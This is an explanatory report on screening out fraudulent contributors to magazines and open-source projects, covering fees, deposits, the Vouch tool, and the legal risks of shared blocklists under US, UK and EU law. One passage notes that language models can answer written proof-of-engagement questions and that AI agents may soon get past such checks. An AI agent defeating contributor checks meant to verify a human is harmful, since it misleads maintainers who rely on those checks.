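**Fees** that are the same for everyone can be too low to deter rich cheaters or too high for poor participants, as Friedman and Resnick show. In one of their examples, membership is worth about ten points to each player over a lifetime, and money matters to rich players only a hundredth as much as to poor ones. By my reckoning, only a fee of about 111 points would deter a rich player from cheating, and no poor player would pay it. An $11 fee means little to a well-funded operator but may be a day's pay for an honest writer in some countries.

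**Deposits** separate honest people from operators better, because honest people get the money back. Suppose a magazine takes a $15 deposit with each pitch, which the writer forfeits if a check flags the pitch as fraud. If the check catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest writers, an operator would lose an average of $12 per attempt, slightly more than the $11.50 an attempt is worth, while an honest writer would lose an average of 15 cents. But a beginner with ten pitches out would have $150 on deposit, and somebody has to judge each case. Forfeited deposits should go to a charity, or the magazine would profit from its mistakes, as email blocklists that charged for removal did. No magazine or employer seems to have published results from such a scheme.

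**Proof of engagement** means asking newcomers to show that they understand what they have submitted. Afroz and colleagues suggest asking programmers why a change is needed, what alternatives failed and how the code works, then watching how they respond to review. In their survey of 229 open-source practitioners, 67% said they were likely to require such proof, while 39% said the same of verified identity or endorsement. A magazine could ask how the writer found a source and what the source was reluctant to discuss. Language models can also answer written questions, and Afroz and colleagues leave open how soon AI agents will get past such checks. A live conversation is harder to fake, but some honest people would also find it harder than answering in writing.

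**Limits on newcomers** are easy to set. Robles and German describe in *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) how GitHub began that year to let projects turn off pull requests, restrict them to collaborators, or cap the number from outsiders. A cap of two requests per account delays an honest beginner slightly, but an operator with fifty accounts can still send a hundred. If the cap instead covers all newcomers together, one operator can use it up and shut out honest beginners.

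Newcomers may not be the main source of the extra work either. Afroz and colleagues estimate that the 294 projects they studied received about 520 more pull requests a week in 2025 than expected from earlier trends. People who sent a project only one request accounted for about 25 of those. This suggests that a rule aimed only at first-time contributors could miss much of the extra work. The figures don't show that established contributors caused it, because some of the other requests will have come from strangers who sent several poor ones in a row.

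### Vouch

Vouch, a tool that controls who may contribute to the terminal program Ghostty, combines an entry requirement with a list of names. Mitchell Hashimoto created both Vouch and Ghostty. Before Vouch existed, he said in SpecStory's *Mitchell Hashimoto on the AI-Assisted Future of Open Source* that bad pull requests used to arrive about once every six months and now seemed to come every other week. He published Vouch on February 5, 2026, and by February 16 more than 3,000 GitHub users had starred it, according to Ecosyste.ms.

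In *Vouch*, the tool's guide, Hashimoto (writing as mitchellh) presents the tool as a substitute for the barrier to entry that AI has removed. It relies on a plain text file with one username per line. A minus sign before a name means the project has denounced that person, and a reason may follow the name. Maintainers add people by commenting "vouch" or "denounce", and a project can keep a second file that lists who may do so.

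When someone opens a pull request, Vouch checks whether the account is vouched, denounced or unknown. It lets through bots and people who already have permission to change the code. A project can have Vouch close requests from everyone else who lacks a vouch, or only from people it has denounced.

Ghostty uses the stricter setting. Under its contributor guide, newcomers must open a discussion and briefly describe what they want to change and why, writing it themselves without AI. If a maintainer replies "!vouch", the newcomer may submit code from then on. Otherwise Vouch closes their requests automatically. Newcomers have to write only a few paragraphs, once for each name, which is much easier on beginners than a charge for every attempt. A language model could write the paragraphs, but a maintainer can read them faster than a code change.

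#### What denouncing adds

Denouncing does little against an operator who changes names. Under Ghostty's setting, an unknown account can't submit code anyway, so denouncing it mainly stops another maintainer from vouching for it later. Under the looser setting, a denounced operator can open a new account and carry on. Denouncing reliably stops only someone who keeps their account, such as a beginner who sent a clumsy change and has years of other work under the same name.

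Whether the denounced names amount to an unaccountable blacklist depends on each project. Anyone can open a public project's file, and a person may see the comment that put them on it. But a reason is optional, and the guide's example, "Submitted AI slop", gives another project nothing to check. The format has no expiry date, so an entry stays until somebody deletes it, and earlier versions of the file usually remain in the project's public history. Hashimoto wrote that he is "not the value police for the world" and leaves the criteria to each project (quoted in Willison, 2026).

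Vouch lets projects read one another's files of vouched and denounced users, which increases the risks. The best argument for sharing is that a newcomer who has proved themselves in one project needn't start again in the next. But each project also inherits the others' mistakes. If fifty projects each have an independent 2% chance of vouching for a particular operator, the chance that at least one does so is about 64%. Denouncements spread the same way, and a person denounced in one project may not know which others copy its file.

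Others can reuse the files without asking. The index that rosslazer built from them gives more weight to vouches from projects with more stars, although stars show how popular a project is, not how carefully its maintainers choose whom to trust. The next step was to let Vouch use the index's scores to approve contributors automatically.

Entries also depend on which website the account is on. Hashimoto has written that Ghostty will leave GitHub because of GitHub's frequent outages. Vouch lets a project note which site a username belongs to, but doesn't require it. After a move, an entry without that note could point to a stranger who has the same username on the new site. A project that moves should check its denounced names one by one.

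#### Critics and results

Robles and German worry more about newcomers nobody vouches for than about people who get denounced. People tend to form ties with others like themselves, so maintainers who choose newcomers may keep choosing people like themselves. Future maintainers come from that group, and a project may run well for years before anyone notices that nobody is ready to take over. Afroz and colleagues make a similar point about restricting access in general. Projects save reviewing time immediately but lose contributors much later.

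Ghostty's rule is milder than some others. Robles and German found that Ladybird, a web browser, no longer accepts public pull requests, and that OpenAI's coding agent Codex accepts outside code by invitation only. Anyone can still ask Ghostty's maintainers for a vouch, and their answer applies to all of that person's later work. Robles and German don't recommend a return to unrestricted contributions, because that would bring back the work of reviewing them.

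Nobody appears to have published figures on whether Vouch works. Ghostty still required a vouch in September 2026, seven months after it began doing so, which suggests that its maintainers find the rule worth keeping but doesn't show how many good contributors gave up. A project that adopts Vouch could measure the effect by counting its bad pull requests and the first-time contributors whose code it accepts, for three months before and after. It should also count the vouch requests that nobody answers, since the people who sent them probably won't complain.

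## Legal liability for sending, keeping and using a shared list

A person named in a shared warning may have a legal claim against the gatekeeper who sent it, the list operator who kept it or the receiver who relied on it. The rules differ between the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, and some also vary between American states. This section describes them in general terms and is not legal advice. A group that plans to keep records on real people should ask a lawyer who knows the law where its members work and where the people on its list live.

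### Can the person sue for defamation?

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. A private email to a single editor meets that last condition. Anyone who repeats an accusation can be as liable as the person who made it.

In the United States, a person suing for defamation usually has to prove that the statement is false and that the sender was at least careless about the truth. A sender who wrote that an invoice carried a different name from the byline can produce the invoice as evidence. Calling a writer an "AI scammer" accuses them of dishonesty in their profession. Many states presume that such an accusation causes harm, so the writer may not need to prove lost income.

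Calling an accusation an opinion helps only if the accusation doesn't imply a fact that someone could prove false. The Supreme Court decided in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a writer can't escape liability just by putting "in my opinion" before a claim that somebody lied. The California Supreme Court's *Barrett v. Rosenthal* concerned an article subtitled "Opinion by Tim Bolen", which accused a doctor of stalking. The trial court treated that accusation as a statement of fact, although it dismissed complaints about most of the defendant's other statements because they asserted nothing provably false.

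The audience also affects how a court reads a word. IP Update's *False Advertising* (2023) describes a dispute between two makers of security software, in which Malwarebytes' program labelled Enigma's products "malicious", a "threat" and "potentially unwanted". A federal appeals court decided that people in that market could take "malicious" and "threat" to mean malware, which experts can check for, but that "potentially unwanted" was too vague to be false. One judge dissented because he thought all three labels were opinions, and he warned that security companies would become afraid to classify programs. The case was about advertising and had not reached trial, but the reasoning probably applies to warnings too. Members of a group that exists to catch invented writers will read "fake persona" as a factual finding.

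American law still protects many honest mistakes. Courts recognise a privilege for people with a common interest, such as two editors who received pitches from the same freelancer. A sender with this privilege is not liable for a false statement made in good faith. Senders lose the privilege if they knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it, acted for another purpose such as revenge, or told more people than the common interest justified. Some states also withdraw it from senders who had no reasonable grounds for what they wrote.

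A message to an editor who is about to pay the writer fits the privilege well. A post to a chat of 300 people, many of whom never use freelancers, fits it badly, and a public list hardly fits it. A Traffic Light Protocol label is useful evidence because it records whom the sender meant to reach. A note of what the sender asked the writer and how the writer answered is also useful, but it can work against the sender. For example, a sender who receives a marriage certificate that explains the name on an invoice, but leaves the entry in place, will struggle to claim good faith.

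England and Wales have a similar privilege, which the sender loses by acting with malice, but the law there is otherwise harder on the sender. Under the Defamation Act 2013, the sender has to prove that the statement is substantially true, though the writer has to show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. A message to a stranger in another field may not do that, but a message to the twelve editors who buy all of a freelancer's work could. The Act protects an honest opinion if the statement indicated its basis, which is another reason to include the observation in every signal.

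A sender in the UK may also face a negligence claim. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords decided that an employer must take reasonable care when writing a reference. A former worker can therefore sue over a careless reference even when the privilege would defeat a defamation claim. It is unclear whether the same duty applies to an editor's warning about a freelancer.

EU countries have their own defamation laws. In Germany, spreading a damaging factual claim is a crime if the claim cannot be shown to be true, though the law makes an exception for people protecting legitimate interests. The SPEECH Act of 2010 gives American groups some protection from foreign claims. It bars US courts from enforcing a foreign defamation judgment unless the foreign law protected speech as well as American law does or the defendant would also have lost in an American court.

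Some American states also have laws against blacklisting workers. In California, an employer who uses a misrepresentation to stop a former employee from getting a job commits a misdemeanor, and the worker can sue for three times the damages.

### Can the person sue for lost business?

People who sue for defamation in the United States often add a claim for tortious interference, which means deliberately and improperly disrupting someone's contracts or likely future business. Sharing true information is generally not improper. Email marketers have brought interference claims against blocklist operators, and those cases are the closest precedents for a list of suspected fraudsters.

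#### e360 against Spamhaus

In 2006 e360 Insight, an Illinois email marketing company, and its founder, David Linhardt, sued Spamhaus for defamation and for interfering with existing and future business. Spamhaus, based in Britain, had listed both as spammers. It answered the complaint but withdrew its answer and its lawyers at the first court appearance, although Judge Charles Kocoras warned that it would lose by default. He entered judgment against it on September 13, 2006 and awarded e360 $11,715,000.

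Linhardt's sworn statement was the only evidence for that sum. Kocoras (2010), in *e360 Insight, LLC et al v. Spamhaus Project, The*, later set out how Linhardt had reached it. He claimed $2,465,000 for lost contracts with three customers. He also valued 45 million email addresses at 25 cents each, subtracted the $2 million he thought the company was then worth, and claimed the remaining $9,250,000 as lost value. The 25 cents was another company's asking price for a database it owned, whereas e360 only rented most of its addresses. Nobody showed that anyone had paid that price.

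Spamhaus returned to the case when e360 tried to collect the damages. In 2007 an appeals court upheld the default judgment but cancelled the damages award and an injunction, according to FindLaw's *e360 Insight v. The Spamhaus Project* (2007). The court rejected Spamhaus's argument that an Illinois court had no power over it, ruling that Spamhaus had given up this objection when it withdrew from the case. Kocoras then had to decide how much harm e360 could prove.

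| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| September 2006 | Award by default | $11,715,000 |
| September 2008 | e360's claim before the new trial | $135,173,577 |
| March 2010 | e360's claim on the eve of the trial | $122,271,346 |
| March 2010 | e360's claim at the end of the trial | $30,000,000 |
| June 2010 | Kocoras's award | $27,002 |
| September 2011 | Award after the second appeal | $3 |

Over five years, e360 had made less than $332,000 in profit. Linhardt assumed that if one message to a provider came back with an error mentioning Spamhaus, the provider had blocked all of e360's mail for the whole year. But according to e360's own records, providers with more than half of its addresses in 2006 had delivered some of its mail. Kocoras accepted only that three customers, who together paid e360 $27,000 a month, would probably have stayed for one more month. He awarded that $27,000, plus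 a dollar for the defamation and a dollar for the lost future business.

Both sides appealed. In *e360 Insight, et al v. Spamhaus Project*, Hamilton (2011) wrote for the appeals court that the $27,000 was e360's revenue, while the law compensates for lost profit, which e360 had not proved. The court reduced the award to one dollar for each of the three claims.

Spamhaus was held liable by default, so no court decided whether the listing was defamatory. The case is therefore poor evidence that list operators are safe, though it shows how hard it can be to prove the losses a listing caused. Spamhaus gave its list away and kept no record of who used it, so e360 could not find out who had blocked its mail. A group that logs every lookup to stop its members from misusing the list would also create the evidence e360 lacked. That is fair to anyone wrongly listed, but members should know that a court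 may order them to hand over the log.

The case also shows the danger of ignoring a lawsuit, even one from another country. In its own account, Spamhaus (2011) blames its first law firm for a procedural blunder and credits Jenner & Block, which handled the appeals for free. Ten volunteers could not count on free representation, so before they share their first warning, they should ask whether any member's insurance would pay for a defense.

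#### The suits against MAPS

MAPS, which sometimes listed innocent senders to put pressure on their hosts, faced several lawsuits in 2000. Most of the companies that sued wanted a court to order their immediate removal from the list.

Harris Interactive, an online polling company, sued MAPS and internet providers that used its list, including AOL and Microsoft. *MAPS Wins First-Round in Spam Case* (Schonwald, 2000) reported that a judge refused a temporary restraining order. According to a MAPS spokesperson, the judge thought Harris had overstated its claim of irreparable harm. Harris had already dropped AOL from the suit because its messages were reaching AOL's customers again.

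Three months later, Exactis did get a restraining order against MAPS, which had listed about 150 of its mail servers. A MAPS official testified that Exactis had sent more than four billion emails that year and that MAPS had cited it in fewer than a dozen complaints. The order required MAPS and the providers using its list to remove the servers, and to withdraw comments suggesting that Exactis's parent company sent spam, according to InternetNews' *24/7 Media Snags Restraining Order Against MAPS* (2000). MAPS replied that Exactis had broken an earlier agreement to stop unsolicited mail. Most people delete spam without reporting it, so the complaints might have reflected only a small part of the problem, but a list operator in court has to rely on the reports it has.

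In January 2001 a court refused a similar order to Media3, a hosting company, partly because Media3 had not shown that staying on the list would cause irreparable injury. InternetNews' *MAPS, Media3 Settle Mail-Blocking Case* (2001) reports that Media3 and MAPS settled that August. MAPS also removed Harris from its list that month, in return for Harris's promise to email only people who had confirmed that they wanted its messages. Harris had dropped its lawsuit almost a year earlier, when Microsoft's Hotmail agreed to accept its mail.

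These results suggest that judges will often ask whether a listed person can still do business. A freelancer whom every magazine in their field refuses would have a stronger case on that point than a pollster who can still reach AOL's customers. Receivers can also be sued, and their decision to accept someone may matter more than whether the list operator removes the entry.

### Does American immunity for blocking tools cover a list of people?

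Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, protects people who filter online material. One part covers those who restrict access in good faith to material they consider objectionable. Another covers those who give others the "technical means" to restrict access, and doesn't mention good faith. An article on CircleID argued that Spamhaus could have used this law to defend itself against e360 but lost the chance because of procedural confusion in the case.

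Joe Jared ran the Osirusoft list, and his software listed the mail server of Pallorium, a detective agency, as an open relay. When the agency's president phoned to report a mistake, Jared swore at him, and hung up when the president threatened to sue. Pallorium did sue, but O'Leary (2007), in *Pallorium, Inc. v. Jared*, wrote for a California appeals court that Jared was immune. It did not matter that his list might also have blocked legitimate mail, because the law depends on what the provider of the filter considers objectionable.

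But the court emphasised that Jared had done "more than make a list". He had written software that let other people test mail servers and automatically added the results to his database. A spreadsheet of suspicious freelancers does neither. Vouch, the tool that can automatically close code proposals from denounced accounts, is closer to Jared's filter. The decision is also unpublished, so California's court rules restrict when lawyers can cite it.

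The larger problem is that Section 230 probably does not protect a decision to turn down an applicant, because refusing to hire or admit somebody does not restrict access to online material. It may still protect the tool that filters a magazine's inbox.

The immunity also depends on motive. In Enigma's lawsuit against Malwarebytes, an appeals court decided in 2019 that Section 230 doesn't protect a company that blocks a rival's product in order to harm competition. Goldman, a law professor, reports in *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* that in June 2024, eight years after Enigma sued, a judge who had twice dismissed the lawsuit let it go ahead. He argues that the case will deter companies from labelling a rival's software as dangerous even when the label is right. A magazine that lists a competitor's star contributor will probably face questions about its motives too.

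Section 230 also protects people who pass on what someone else wrote online. The California Supreme Court ruled that Ilena Rosenthal, who had reposted the stalking accusation against the doctor, was immune. *Batzel v. Smith* (2003) involved something closer to a warning network. A handyman emailed the Museum Security Network, which circulates warnings about stolen art, to say that a client owned paintings looted by the Nazis. The network's operator sent the email to his subscribers, and the client sued. A federal appeals court ruled that the operator was immune if he had reasonably believed the handyman meant the email for publication.

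List operators in the United States therefore have a fairly strong legal position if they forward signals unchanged and ask senders to confirm that they want the signals forwarded. Operators who rewrite signals lose some of that protection, because they may become responsible for what they add. The original sender is never immune under this rule. The UK and the EU have no equally broad immunity. A service there that hosts other people's accusations can generally lose its protection if it learns that one is unlawful and leaves it up.

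### Is the list a regulated consumer report?

The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers reports that employers use to decide whom to hire, as well as credit files. It imposes duties on "consumer reporting agencies", which include anyone who, "for monetary fees, dues, or on a cooperative nonprofit basis", regularly gathers or evaluates information about individuals to supply consumer reports to others. A consumer report is a communication from such an agency about matters such as a person's character or general reputation, when someone uses it, or expects to use it, to decide on credit, insurance or employment.

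Ten small employers who keep a joint list of suspicious applicants and consult it when they hire would fit this wording closely, even if they charge nothing and a volunteer runs the list. American shops reported theft by their workers to a similar shared database, Esteem, which other shops used to screen applicants. In *Goode v. LexisNexis* (2012), a federal judge in Pennsylvania allowed workers to continue a lawsuit under the Act against the company that ran Esteem.

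The Act makes an exception for a report that covers only the sender's own dealings with the person. An employer who tells another employer that an applicant gave it a false reference is therefore not issuing a consumer report. The exception doesn't cover a list operator who passes on what other members experienced, so a warning that would be exempt if one employer sent it directly to another can become subject to the Act when it goes through a shared database.

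It is less clear whether the Act covers other gatekeepers. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission wrote in 2011 that "employment" could include some contractors and volunteers, but several federal judges have since decided that the rules protect only employees. So it is unclear whether the Act covers a magazine that commissions freelancers. It probably does not cover a scholarly journal that pays its authors nothing, or a software project deciding whether to accept code. A college is more likely to be covered if it uses a list to decide on student loans than if it uses the list only to decide whom to interview.

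An employer who uses a list that the Act covers has to take these steps:

1. Before consulting the list, tell the applicant in a separate document and get written permission.
2. Before rejecting the applicant because of an entry, send them a copy of the report and a summary of their rights, and give them a reasonable time to reply.
3. After rejecting them, give them the list operator's name and contact details, explain that the operator did not make the decision, and tell them that they can get a free copy of their file within 60 days and dispute what it contains.

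The list operator must follow reasonable procedures to make entries as accurate as possible, show people their files, and investigate disputes, usually within 30 days. It must also drop most negative information after seven years, except in reports used to hire for some well-paid jobs.

If a group wilfully breaches the Act in how it treats someone, that person can claim between $100 and $1,000 without proving a financial loss. A list of 500 real people could cost its operator between $50,000 and $500,000, before lawyers' fees and any punitive damages. Since the Ramirez case, which concerned false matches with a list of terrorists, people can claim this money in federal court only if the breach did them concrete harm, for example because a false report about them reached a business.

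### Is the group handling personal data lawfully?

The United States has no general federal privacy law, though some gatekeepers must follow rules for their sector. Colleges, for example, generally need a student's consent before sharing the student's records. The rule has exceptions, such as for financial aid and transfers to another school, and it doesn't cover applicants who never attended.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it are much broader and apply to organised records of identifiable people, including a spreadsheet that volunteers maintain. An invented person has no data rights, but the person operating the persona does, as does anyone whose name the operator used.

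#### A legal basis

A group needs a legal reason for keeping and sharing each kind of information. The usual reason is "legitimate interests", which requires the group to identify its interest, show that it needs the data, and weigh that interest against the rights of the person the data is about. The GDPR's introduction recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate interest where the processing is "strictly necessary". Sharing the details of a payment account that two invented writers have used would probably pass this test, but copying a freelancer's full correspondence to twenty magazines because one editor found it odd probably would not.

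The rules are stricter for data about criminal offences. Under the GDPR, a private group may handle such data only if EU or national law authorises it. In the Netherlands, private organisations that share lists of suspected offenders generally need a permit from the data protection authority. UK law counts data about alleged offences, including fraud, as criminal offence data. An entry that only records a mismatched invoice may fall outside these rules, but putting it in a file called "Suspected fraudsters" makes it an allegation of a crime.

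The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has an exception that lets members of an "anti-fraud organisation" share offence data when necessary to prevent fraud. The term covers any body that helps people share information for that purpose, so a small association could qualify. It would need a written policy explaining how it complies with the law and when it deletes data.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, encourages organisations to share personal information carefully to tackle scams and fraud. In November 2024, it advised them that the law doesn't prevent this. It recommended assessing the risks beforehand, agreeing in writing who is responsible for what, and choosing a legal basis before sharing.

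In 2009 the same regulator raided the Consulting Association and exposed its blacklist of building workers. The association kept files on 3,213 people and let more than forty construction companies check names against them for a fee. Many entries concerned union activity or complaints about safety. Ian Kerr, who ran the list, was fined £5,000 for failing to register it. Hundreds of workers later sued the companies, and in 2016 several companies apologised and paid compensation totalling far more than Kerr's fine.

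#### Telling the person

A group that gets someone's personal data from another source must normally tell that person within a month, or when it first shares the data if that is sooner. It must explain who holds the data, why, and where it came from. There is an exception when telling the person would seriously undermine the purpose of holding the data, and the UK has another for preventing or detecting crime. These exceptions can justify a delay while an editor checks whether other magazines are about to pay an impostor. They would be hard to apply to an entry that stays on the list for years.

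A magazine should also state on its submissions page that it may share contributors' details with other editors to check for fraud. The law requires the magazine to tell contributors, when it collects their details, what kinds of organisations may receive them. This notice doesn't replace telling someone about a particular accusation.

People can ask for a copy of the information a group holds about them, have mistakes corrected and object to its use. A group that corrects or deletes an entry must tell everyone who received it unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Numbered signals make this much easier. Members should write every entry assuming its subject will read it.

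#### Scores that others rely on

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-634/21 on December 7, 2023, that producing a score can itself be such a decision. List operators therefore cannot avoid this rule merely by supplying a score and leaving the final decision to somebody else.

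A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a low score. When she asked SCHUFA to explain the score, it told her the score and how scoring works in general, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. The court decided that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the agency would not have made the decision and the lender would not know how the score worked.

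A reputation index that calculates a score for each contributor could fall under this ruling if projects or employers rely on it heavily. So could a list that automatically marks anyone with three flags as a fraud. A signal written by a person, with no score, probably would not. The decision must also seriously affect the person, as refusing a job or loan usually does and refusing an essay may not. Where the ruling applies, the operator generally needs the person's explicit consent, a specific law that allows the automated decision, or a contract that makes it necessary.

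On the same day, the court decided in two other SCHUFA cases that a credit agency may not keep data about a person's release from debts for longer than the public insolvency register does. The German register keeps it for six months, but SCHUFA had kept it for three years. A private list that copies its entries from a public source should therefore delete them when the source does. In 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet in Austria, the court ruled that people can demand an understandable explanation of how an automated system used their data.

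#### Changes in 2026

The UK has loosened its version of these rules. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations that need to use data to prevent or detect crime no longer have to weigh that interest against the person's rights, but they must still show that the use is necessary. The Act also allows more decisions by computer alone, if the organisation tells the person and lets them reply, contest the decision and ask for a human review. The SCHUFA judgment came after Brexit, so it doesn't bind British courts.

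Since June 2026, the Act has required organisations to provide a way to complain about how they use personal data and to acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. This applies to small groups too, so anyone running a British list with no contact address is now breaking the law.

The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reword several parts of the GDPR, including the rule on automated decisions. A group with members in the EU should check the current text before it adopts any score.

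### Is a joint refusal an illegal boycott?

Any magazine may decide on its own not to work with someone, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with competitors to refuse the same person. American antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and two old Supreme Court cases show the difference.

In *Cement Manufacturers Protective Association v. United States* (1925), cement companies had told one another about builders who used several contracts for one job to get more cheap cement than the job needed. The Supreme Court found nothing illegal in sharing information that helped sellers avoid fraud, since the companies had not agreed on what to do with it. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs, and the guild told its members which shops to refuse. The Court ruled that the boycott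 was illegal, even if copying the designs was wrong.

Courts have since become more lenient towards groups with little market power. Ten small magazines that agreed to refuse one freelancer would probably not control enough of the market to harm competition, but the largest buyers in a field might. A successful antitrust plaintiff can recover three times their losses. An agreement to refuse adds little for a small group, since its members can reach the same decision separately after checking.

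A recent case tested how far shared principles count as an agreement. In 2024 four scholars sued Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and three other academic publishers over rules against submitting a paper to more than one journal at a time and against paying peer reviewers. According to Higher Ed Dive, they also objected to limits on sharing their own work. The publishers belonged to STM, the trade association that now runs the Integrity Hub, and the Hub's duplicate check helps enforce the rule against submitting to several journals at once.

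On January 30, 2026, Judge Hector Gonzalez dismissed the case. He found that the scholars had offered no direct evidence of a conspiracy. He regarded STM's principles as non-binding guidelines on best practice, and wrote that accepting the scholars' reading of them meant looking "outside the four corners of the document". Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Suit Against Elsevier, Academic Publishers Dismissed* (2026) reports that he also found the scholars had not established the court's authority over the publishers.

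The scholars appealed. In June the American Antitrust Institute (2026), which campaigns for strong enforcement of competition law, filed a brief supporting them. It argued that the publishers had explicitly agreed to follow the principles as a condition of membership, and that courts have often treated ethical principles as binding agreements. If the appeals court accepts this, groups will have to be more careful about what they require members to sign. Even if it does not, a charter that obliged members to refuse everyone on the list would supply the direct evidence that Gonzalez found missing. A rule that each member must investigate and decide alone, like those of FS-ISAC and Lantern, is much safer, as long as members follow it.

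Competition law in the EU and the UK also prohibits collective boycotts, but it allows some information sharing. In *Asnef-Equifax* (2006), the EU's Court of Justice decided that a register like the one Spanish lenders used to exchange information about borrowers doesn't normally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the lenders cannot identify one another through it, and all lenders can join on equal terms. A group of editors that admitted only friends would defeat the purpose of the last condition, and outsiders might fairly complain.

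### Which laws protect people who share warnings?

Several laws protect people who exchange warnings, but they were written for particular industries. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 sounds most relevant. It lets private organisations share information about cyber threats with one another and the government, and protects them from lawsuits and antitrust claims when they follow its rules.

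The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act probably does not cover a warning about a fake author, because it deals with threats to computer systems and the information in them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), the government programme that carries out the Act defines an indicator as a technical sign that an attack is imminent, under way or may have already happened. An impostor who emails an essay isn't attacking the magazine's computers. The Act also requires organisations to remove personal information from what they share, and a warning about an applicant often contains little else. The Act might cover part of a warning about a North Korean IT worker, such as the address of a server to which the worker sent stolen files.

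The law's protections could also lapse again. They lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since renewed them only for short periods, most recently until December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to include limits on government pressure over online speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). In November, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend the protections to 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

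Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of security companies, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change in how much companies share despite the uncertainty, but he thought it might have discouraged new organisations from starting. That may be the greater risk for small gatekeepers, since groups with established habits and lawyers can wait for Congress to act, while a new group of volunteers may decide not to begin.

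Banks have legal protections for sharing information that don't cover a magazine or an open-source project. American financial institutions that register with the Treasury may share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing. In the UK, the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 protects banks and certain other regulated businesses from some claims when they share customer information to fight economic crime. Many American states protect employers who give honest references about former workers. Those laws may help an employer who answers a colleague's question, but not one who posts to a list.

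Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, protects firms for a limited time when they act on a suspicion. It is meant to begin with banks, telephone companies and digital platforms. If a bank receives information suggesting that an account belongs to a scammer, it may block the account while it investigates, and the customer cannot sue over the block if the bank acted in good faith and proportionately. The protection ends when the bank establishes whether the activity is a scam, or after 28 days if that is sooner. If the suspicion was wrong, the bank must promptly undo the block where it reasonably can.

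This law doesn't protect small gatekeepers either, but they can copy its terms. An editor who receives a signal could hold a payment for up to 28 days while checking it, then pay or refuse based on the evidence. The delay could still break a contract that sets an earlier payment date, so the magazine would need to allow for a hold in its contract terms before commissioning the work. A four-week delay would also hurt a freelancer who needs the money for rent much more than a bank customer with a second account, and most checks on a byline take an afternoon.

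## Running a shared list that answers for its entries

The law leaves a group to decide most practical questions about its list, such as how long an entry lasts and who hears an appeal. Email administrators worked through many of these questions years ago. Lewis and Sergeant published their advice as RFC 6471, one of the numbered documents in which internet engineers record standards and good practice. In these documents, MUST marks an absolute requirement, and SHOULD marks a rule to follow unless there is a good reason not to. The advice covers public lists of addresses, but a group with a private list can start from it too.

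A group that lists people needs more than this, because a wrong entry can make someone lose a job or a bank account. Two large British lists of people, run in opposite ways, help show what else it needs.

### A fraud database and a secret file

Cifas, a not-for-profit organisation, runs the National Fraud Database, where banks, insurers, shops and telephone companies record frauds. Most search it before accepting a customer. Cifas says members searched its databases more than 49 million times in 2023. Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reported that members recorded over 444,000 cases in 2025, the most in any year. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reported more than 220,000 for the first half of 2026, from nearly 800 members. Since 59% of those were identity frauds, the name in a record often belongs to a victim, and members must clearly distinguish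 victims from suspects.

Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* set four conditions for filing a case:

1. The member has reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted a fraud or financial crime.
2. The evidence is clear, relevant and rigorous.
3. The person's conduct fits one of Cifas's defined types of case.
4. The member has itself refused, withdrawn or ended a product because of the fraud. Cifas makes an exception if the member had to provide the product or the person had already received its full benefit.

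The fourth condition stops a bank from warning others about a customer it is happy to keep. Other members should treat the record, usually called a marker, as a reason for more checks, not for automatic refusal. An ombudsman at the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms, described this as Cifas's guidance in decision *DRN-6094969*.

Someone who wants a marker removed first asks Cifas for a copy of the record, then complains to the member that filed it. If the member refuses, Cifas reviews the case, according to its *Complaints Form*. The Financial Ombudsman Service can also review what the financial firm did. Its *Fraud markers* explains that it cannot take complaints about the database itself and that the firm first has up to eight weeks to reply.

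UK law normally gives Cifas a month to provide the copy. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *Financial Ombudsman received 53,600 cases* reports that 51% of cases closed within three months of an investigation starting. A wrongly listed person who needed every step could wait about six months for a decision, and many would wait longer.

Outsiders cannot tell how often fraud markers are wrong. The ombudsman upheld 26% of complaints across all financial products in April to June 2026, or 30% excluding those about commission on car loans, but a separate rate for fraud markers does not seem to be public. *IC-390844-H7K1* (2025) records that the data protection regulator (ICO) refused a request in June 2025 for statistics on complaints about Cifas markers. For illustration, if 1% of the cases from early 2026 were mistaken, members would have made about 2,200 mistakes in six months.

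The Consulting Association, Ian Kerr's blacklist of building workers, had no such conditions. According to Personnel Today's *Blacklisting ban call after construction sector data protection scandal*, each company paid £3,000 a year plus £2.20 for each person's details, and the regulator reportedly seized invoices for up to £7,500. If a £7,500 invoice included the annual fee, the rest would have paid for about 2,000 checks.

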